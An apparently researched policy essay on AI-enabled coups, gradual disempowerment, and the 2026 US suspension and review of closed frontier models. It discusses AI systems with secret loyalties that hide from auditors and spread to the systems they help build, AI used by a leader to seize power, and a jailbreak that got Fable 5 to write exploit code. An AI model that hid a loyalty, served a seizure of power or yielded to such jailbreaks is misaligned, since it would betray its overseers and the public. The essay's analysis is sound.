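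Political donations don't guarantee the policies donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. But laws are easier to block than to pass. As the network's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

### Why rulers need other people

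Election money buys influence over people who hold power, but taking power outright requires more help. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues describe that help in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Under their selectorate theory, a ruler stays in office by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support he can't do without. In a democracy that means a large share of the voters, but in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and officials.

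Suppose a ruler has $100 million to share among his supporters. If he needs 10,000 of them, each gets $10,000. If he needs only 100, each gets $1 million. He can simply pay a small coalition, but with a large one he may do better to build roads and schools, which all of his supporters can use.

The drawback of a small coalition for the ruler is that each of the 100 supporters is harder to replace than each of the 10,000, and can ask for more. The ruler doesn't have to give an AI system a share, and the system's owner can copy it. If AI did the work of most of those 100 people, the ruler could keep nearly all the money and would have far fewer people to fear.

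Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute. They are concerned with systems much more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and enough of them refusing can stop him.
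2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
3. A leader could arrange for that AI to obey him, openly or secretly.
4. He could then seize power, or keep it, without the people who might have refused.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson gave Ghana as an example of the first step. After a military coup there, discontent was so widespread that the regime eventually handed power back. He also pointed to American soldiers, who are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president would have great difficulty getting their help in a coup.

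To explain why that expectation about colleagues matters, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and so tend to side with whoever they think will win. A minority can succeed if everyone else believes it already has. For the same reason, a plotter might not need to control every AI system in an army. Davidson suggested that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis.

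### Loyalty and exclusive access

The third step could happen without anyone planning a coup. Forethought imagines a country that hurriedly buys military robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. A company might likewise train its research systems to follow any legal instruction, because extra ethical limits slow the work down.

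A rule that AI must obey the law would help, but less so in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about what the law is. A system that always waited for a court ruling might be useless in a war, while one that always followed the president's interpretation could help him ignore the court.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would have a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, but would behave normally until they needed it. Forethought thinks senior executives of a leading AI company are the people most likely to benefit, since they control how the company trains its models. Today it would be hard to plant such a loyalty in a major model without somebody noticing, because so many people are involved in training. If AI did most of the research, far fewer people would be able to notice. A compromised system might also pass the loyalty on to systems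 it helped build, so a military that inspected only the finished product could miss it.

The remaining danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Companies already use their models internally for months before release, but many employees have access during that time. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to limit who can use a model's full abilities. Forethought worries that a chief executive or president could demand an exemption from those limits. Keeping models closed contributes more directly to this danger than to the others, because nobody can keep exclusive access to a model after publishing its weights.

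Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties more likely. An executive with much better research systems than anyone else could use them to hide a loyalty, and outside auditors might not have systems good enough to find it.

### From control of AI to control of a state

Forethought divides AI-enabled coups into those that use military AI and those that follow more familiar patterns. In the first kind, a leader takes control of the robots that have replaced human soldiers, or of enough of them to prevent the rest of the army from intervening. He might do this through the official chain of command or through loyalty to him secretly built into the robots' AI.

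Someone could also build a private military force even if the state hasn't automated its army. Today that would take many people and a long time, and the government would notice. Forethought imagines a company that uses AI to automate first its research and then its factories, so that it can make weapons quickly with almost no staff. This scenario requires the most assumptions, because the company needs a large lead in AI, robots that can do most physical work, and a government that doesn't act in time.

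Elected leaders could concentrate power with much less new technology. In what scholars call an executive coup, a head of government gradually removes the checks on his power until no court or legislature can stop him. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader plan his moves, watch his opponents, and enforce laws selectively even if he lacked the staff to do so. It could also replace officials who might object, including those who run elections.

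More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups have been very rare in mature democracies. Davidson thinks those democracies are more vulnerable to executive coups. That makes the erosion of democracy by an elected leader the most plausible of these dangers, since countries have already lost their democracies this way without AI.

Most of the distinctively AI-related steps are still forecasts.

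| Step | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need people who can refuse | Observed | Ghana's return to civilian rule, described by Filan's guest |
| AI takes over skilled work | Beginning | Anthropic's own figures on its research |
| AI replaces enough soldiers and officials to make their refusal harmless | Forecast | No state has done this |
| Military AI obeys one leader even against the law | Forecast | Military AI already follows instructions, but human operators are responsible for keeping it legal, according to Forethought |
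| AI hides a loyalty from capable auditors | Shown only in crude form | Researchers have trained deceptive models, but Forethought calls the deception basic and easy to discover |
| A few people have far better AI than everyone else | Partly observed | Developers use models before release, but rivals have stayed close |
| A small group uses AI to seize a stable democracy | Forecast | No known case |

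### Whether employees are still a check

Employees of AI companies currently have some power over their leaders. After the Bores race, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to Brockman's political giving that he backed out of a planned donation of $25 million of his own money to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. He had already given $25 million that year, so the staff stopped only the second half of his giving.

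Brockman had reason to listen, because rivals would hire OpenAI's engineers. If AI could do their jobs, an executive could more easily let them leave.

Anthropic's figures suggest that this may be starting. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work, so the figure doesn't mean Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

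Supervisors can refuse too, but there may be fewer of them. Suppose a project needs 50 researchers now but only five supervisors later. Any of the 50 might warn the public about a secret loyalty, but a plotter would later have to keep only five people quiet or ignorant. The rise from 1 to 26 percent took six months, so a company that relies on its staff to prevent abuse shouldn't assume it will always have enough of them.

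### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose political power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each company or agency may have a sensible reason to replace some of its people with cheaper AI. If they all do, strikes and protests may no longer disrupt companies or governments much.

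The process could reinforce itself. Companies that make more money from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and officials who rely on AI for advice may understand less about what they are approving. People might still vote throughout, but have much less ability to punish a government that ignores the result.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future with states that live on resource rents, the income from owning a resource such as oil. Such a state has less reason to educate its people or keep them content, because its income doesn't depend much on their work. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies would lose interest in people in the same way if most of their income came from AI. Forethought makes the same comparison and adds that citizens with less economic power would be less able to resist a coup.

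Norway shows that a state can have enormous oil income and remain a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI income becomes important. They probably still have time. In the US, for example, individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024, so the government still depends heavily on people who work.

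People also still have political leverage over the industry. By the 2026 elections, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres. Sledge found that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

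A gradual loss of influence would in one respect be harder to stop than a coup, because there would be no leaders for a court to charge or for soldiers to disobey. If a thousand companies each replace some of their workers with AI, none of them has done anything illegal, and an audit for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong.

### What could prevent a seizure of power

Competition between developers makes exclusive access harder to get. Because the lead keeps passing from one developer to another, an executive who wanted to use his company's models against the state would probably face rivals with models nearly as good. Forethought agrees that a single dominant developer would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk when there are several developers.

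Competition offers less protection against a president, who might be able to obtain models from all the developers at once. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an early indication of how far a company can resist. Rival developers also can't do much to stop a coup once it begins unless someone with real force is willing to use their models against it.

Courts can rule against a president long before he controls every institution, but they depend on police and officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did those jobs, a court order would take effect only if the systems carried it out. Before AI replaced these officials, courts and legislatures would therefore have to decide whose orders it must follow.

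Physical limits make the military versions much less likely in the near future. An army of robots needs factories and large numbers of chips, which even rich developers can struggle to get. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that the cost could fall below $1. But nobody has yet built a robot that can match people at all the tasks a soldier has to do, so the low price is hypothetical. An elected leader who wanted to use AI for surveillance or selective prosecution would not need robots.

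A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems. If they had hidden aims, he might win power and then lose it to them. That should worry him, but it might not stop someone overconfident or afraid of losing office.

Fear of a coup could lead to one. A president who believed that an AI company was about to seize power might take control of the company first, and might sincerely think he was defending the constitution. His opponents would then have more reason to fear him and try to take control themselves. He might also merge the leading developers into a single national project to make them easier to watch. That would create the kind of dominant project that Forethought considers most dangerous, with the president in a position to command it.

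Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and recommends oversight by more than one branch of government. A president worried about corporate coups can accept both recommendations without weakening his case against the companies. If he asks for power to inspect their models but refuses to let Congress inspect his own use of AI, he guards against a coup by others but makes it easier to carry out one himself.

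## What closed models let a government do

A president can inspect or restrict a frontier model much more easily when it is closed, because he needs the cooperation of only a few companies. In June 2026 the government got that cooperation from two of them in two weeks.

### The case for closure

For a government, the best argument for closed models starts with software flaws. A model that can find weak points in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief. If the developer publishes the weights, both get the model on the same day, but a developer that keeps the model closed can give it to the bank first.

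Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software and that defenders can fix 50 a day. If attackers get the model at the same time as defenders, the average flaw stays open for 10 days. That makes 10,000 flaw-days in which somebody could attack. With a head start of 10 days, defenders fix 500 flaws before attackers begin, and the other 500 stay open for an average of five days. Exposure falls to 2,500 flaw-days. For N flaws, r fixes a day and a head start of T days,

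exposure = (N − rT)² / 2r

as long as T is too short to fix everything. Because of the square, the first days of a head start are worth the most. Real defenders are slower than this, since a small hospital may take months to install a fix, but even a short delay before public release could prevent many attacks.

A government also gains other powers from closure, and each depends on something that closure alone doesn't provide.

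| Power | What it requires | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the model to adversaries | Weights that nobody can steal, and a developer that knows its customers | Lost, though limits on chips may still make large models hard to run |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | A developer that complies | Lost, except for the developer's own hosted version |
| Detect misuse through accounts | Records, and staff or software to search them | Survives only where a hosting company keeps records |
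| Get access first | An agreement or a law, and officials who can test the model | Survives if the developer hands the model over before publishing |
| Choose who else gets early access | A list of users and a developer that enforces it | Ends on the day of publication |
| Supervise a few firms | Few developers, and officials who understand the models | Survives for training, but not for the people who modify and run copies |

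Detecting misuse reduces ordinary users' privacy. Anthropic required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. A government that obtained those records could see what journalists or opposition politicians had asked.

Testing before release is arguably more important for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model once it is out. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the American review of new models is therefore wrong to exclude open-weight models. The essay calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

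### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the company needed a licence before it could export either model or give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who reposted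 the statement under the same title, ran a script that tried Fable 5 every minute, and the model stopped working at 9:59 that evening.

Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and many requests come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for coding tools and automated agents that might pass a foreign employee's request to the models unnoticed. The government could get a closed model switched off in an evening, but it could not block only foreign users.

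In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was instead worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

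Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that three other models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. But if the results are right, the directive could not have denied China the ability that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, because a Chinese model already had it.

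Officials defended the decision without publishing their evidence. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the same center tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

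Acting quickly is still defensible, because a bypass that works on a harmless task might also work on a dangerous one, and officials may not have time to find out. Suspending a closed model is reversible, so a mistake would mean days or weeks of lost use. But officials who can easily reverse a suspension have less reason to demand good evidence before ordering one.

### From suspension to release

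On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. The four members of Congress (2026) asked what tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before the directive, and which official could restore access.

Lutnick partly answered the last question on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the less protected model but came back first, probably because the government could check the names of its users. The list also avoided having to establish every user's nationality.

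Under the second letter, Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and reimpose wider restrictions if circumstances changed.

He withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would now reach the wrong users. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the directive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

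Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous material. It said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An open-weight developer could not have applied this fix to copies of its model that people were already running.

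Foreigners got Fable 5 back once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, so officials seem to have issued the directive more because of the jailbreak than because of the users' nationality.

Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, provide computing power for government research, and share reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government.

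### How the government approved GPT-5.6's customers

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI had shown the government the model beforehand, and the government had asked the company to limit the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch.

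The Guardian reported that the government approved access "customer by customer", according to SAN, an American news site. Two White House offices that deal with cybersecurity and technology made the request. Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even the limited release. The administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch on 8 July, according to Axios.

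OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. It received no order like the one sent to Anthropic, but it had just watched Anthropic lose its best product. Altman would have known that the government could do the same to OpenAI.

If a leading model stays in front for about seven weeks, the recent average on Epoch AI's index, the twelve-day delay was equal to roughly a quarter of that time, and Anthropic's nineteen-day suspension to nearly two-fifths. A government that delays one developer and not its rival can therefore affect which of them wins customers.

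### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Neither intervention followed an established procedure, although on 2 June President Trump had ordered officials to create one. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would consult other officials and then decide whether a model had passed the threshold to become a "covered frontier model".

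Developers would then be able to follow a voluntary sequence:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

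The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the partners may get it some time before the public does. The order sets no length for the partners' early access.

Another part of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. The Treasury is to organise a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs. This is the head start from the earlier calculation, and a closed model suits it well.

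The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to several gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find a danger, and the order provides no new money. Federal computers would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make those computers attractive to spies.

The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. An essay in Just Security doubted that Trump could have claimed such a power, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it, and predicted that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later Commerce used one of them, and Anthropic complied the same evening. Kessler later told Congress that developers who avoided the voluntary route knew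 his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

On 5 June Trump also signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, those systems must be reliable and controllable and comply with the law and government policy.

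NSPM-11 also directs senior defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The case for closed models depends heavily on this security. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, the government can no longer deny it the model, while American customers still face all the restrictions.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then discussed the framework with selected companies.

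Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of those discussions. More than 25 groups from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the largest developers because everyone else has to guess at the rules.

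By mid-October the administration still had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), a policy expert at the Center for American Progress, wrote that the public did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. It was also unclear whether a developer could share a covered model with a foreign government.

The government has good reasons to keep the cyber test secret. A published test would show adversaries which attacks worry American officials most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release and the appeals process without revealing any test questions.

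Secrecy especially hurts new developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbyists in Washington and can ask officials what they want. A small company may have to delay a product or drop a risky feature because it doesn't know whether the government will object. If investors favour companies that already have approval in response, the review will increase the concentration that made it easy to run.

### How little the law limits these powers

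Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said that no interagency review took place and that the bureau didn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

It isn't clear that the department had the authority it claimed. American export law covers software and technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights would probably count as an export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology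 or source code was transferred. A pending bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers are enough to copy its abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review draws a close comparison with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but export rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By that logic, the possibility of distillation doesn't make every chatbot answer an export.

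The directive was also much broader than its stated reason. It cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet it covered users in Canada. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign spies, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on access. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gives a court less reason to rule on them before officials use the power again.

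To get its models back, Anthropic had to satisfy the officials who had restricted them, not win a lawsuit, and those officials could restrict its next model too. That gives a company a strong incentive to negotiate, even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

### Favouritism and executive power

The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, argues that requiring approval before release gives an administration leverage over developers, because they can't earn revenue from a model until it is approved. Anthropic's promises in June were mostly sensible, but a company whose best product is unavailable is in a poor position to refuse an unreasonable demand, such as changing how its model answers questions about the president.

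*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, gives a more partisan example. Before an election, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Conner presents this as a possibility, not something the administration has done, and acknowledges that another administration might have acted against Mythos in much the same way, and that there may have been good reason to do so.

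Its author opposes this administration, but people closer to the political right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary system for approving models. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired experts to prepare for them.

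Two cases in one month may be too few to call this "licensing". Still, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, and Anthropic restored Fable 5, only after officials agreed, and both companies had reason to think that refusing would leave them worse off than complying. If an unwritten rule has that effect, it constrains a developer much as a licence would, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a statute could provide.

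The combination of these powers is also worrying. The executive branch decides which models are covered, gets access before outsiders do, helps choose who gets access next, and can have a model withdrawn by letter. The order gives Congress and the courts no comparable early access. For a few weeks, a president could have better AI than nearly everyone outside the developer, including the people responsible for checking his power. That power is far from the exclusive control that Forethought fears, because current models can't replace an army, and many of the developer's employees can use them too. But this arrangement would be much more dangerous with more capable models.

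Congress could keep most of the security benefit while limiting the abuse. The Center for American Progress proposes a law that would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. A time limit would matter most in a case like Fable 5. If the government had to show a judge its evidence within, say, ten days, it could still switch off a dangerous model overnight but could not use the suspension to bargain indefinitely.

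### What export law can do about published weights

Export law is weakest against published models, which are the hardest to recall. Biden's January 2025 rule put certain closed weights under export control but excluded published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open models outside the system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

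The exclusion is practical, because a licence requires a sender to ask permission before sending an item abroad, and once anyone can download the weights, there is no single sender. The general export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer might exempt its model by publishing the weights. The government therefore has more power over a cautious developer that keeps its model closed than over one that publishes the weights.

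A government could in principle require developers to get a licence before releasing a model's weights. Another Just Security essay objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that criminals at home could still misuse the models. The point about domestic criminals applies to most export controls, which are meant to stop foreigners. The point about open access is harder to answer, since a file can't be both free for anyone to download and limited to approved people.

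Once a model is published, controls can work only at what Khawam calls the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, because a large model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. A government can also ask cloud companies to watch for dangerous uses of the models they host, though users with enough hardware could avoid those companies.

A government can also target the developer. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts what others may export to them. A listing could make it harder for a company to get the American technology it needs to train its next model, but it would not affect copies of its current model already on other people's computers.

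A rule against publishing American weights would also raise a constitutional question that courts left unresolved in the 1990s. At the time, the government classified strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to put his encryption program online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

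President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996. Three years later an appeals court panel ruled that the limits on publication were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules again, and the rehearing never finished. Bernstein's side got most of what it wanted in practice, but no final appellate ruling that would bind the government now.

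Weights may also have a weaker claim to free speech protection than his program did. Programmers can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by SAN, sees no reason to automatically protect the distribution of weights, which he distinguishes from research papers and readable code. A developer could answer that researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and that publishing them is therefore part of scientific exchange.

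The June directive didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic was selling access and had no plan to publish. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit relied on the limits of export law, not the First Amendment. The test would come if the government tried to stop an American developer such as Meta from publishing a model. Like Bernstein, Meta would be asking for permission to put a file online.

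## How long a closed lead lasts

Closed models protect a state only while its rivals have nothing as good. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model could already find the flaws that led to the restrictions on Fable 5. American models were still months ahead on harder hacking tasks. A government that wants to use that lead needs to know roughly how long it will last and what could end it early.

### How rivals catch up

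A lead often ends because another developer works out the same technique. A developer can hide how it trained a model, but once the model is on sale, everyone knows what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details private. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 the following January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the closed model it matched. DeepSeek also published its method, so other developers didn't have to rediscover it. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on answers from OpenAI's models, so the case doesn't show how quickly DeepSeek could have caught up alone.

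Engineers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, especially about what failed. The chief executive of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist of Tencent both returned to China from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that they are exceptions. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Qian is probably right that few researchers return, but one person who remembers which experiments failed could save a rival months, so a count of researchers may understate what a country loses.

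### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

To distil another company's model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own weaker model on the answers. Answers that contain code or worked reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer might also reach, so individual accounts would not necessarily have stood out.

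Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to the false accounts and to the breach of its terms, including its limits on where people may use Claude. Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins, which is a fair question because Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. Several Chinese labs reject the accusation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter rules against its Chinese competitors.

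A developer that copies a closed model through distillation can learn only from the outputs it can get from that model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at other work. This is plausible because developers of closed models block many requests for attack code, which leaves few examples to copy. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 less on hacking.

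A developer could prevent distillation altogether by keeping its best model to itself, but then it would have no customers to pay for the next one.

### Theft of weights

Theft could end a lead in a day, because even a very large model's weights fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The developer might not notice the theft, since it would still have its own copy, and its government would then keep planning around a lead that no longer existed.

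Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

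RAND thought that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that getting there would take years and probably need help from national security agencies.

Companies publish little about how well they protect their weights. The standard Anthropic applied to its strongest model in May 2025 covered criminal groups and corporate spies, but not foreign governments that targeted the company. That standard is closest to RAND's third level. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, directed officials to help companies protect their weights, which suggests that the administration doubted companies could keep out a determined state on their own. If they can't, keeping American models closed protects them better from criminals than from China, the rival Washington worries about most.

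### How far behind the followers are

People usually measure a lead by how long ago closed models first matched today's best open one. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to compare the best open model with earlier closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

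These scores are uncertain by several points, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having matched a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By this generous rule, open models were four months behind on average. The gap rose to six months if an open model had to score higher outright. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the lead had grown slightly, if it had changed at all.

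The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer delay for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. It tested models on hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

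CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to all the results, on a scale where a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this measure, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a delay of only two months.

On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The gap is probably wider on PortBench partly because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. The two tests also measure different skills, which may explain some of the difference.

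### The gap in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

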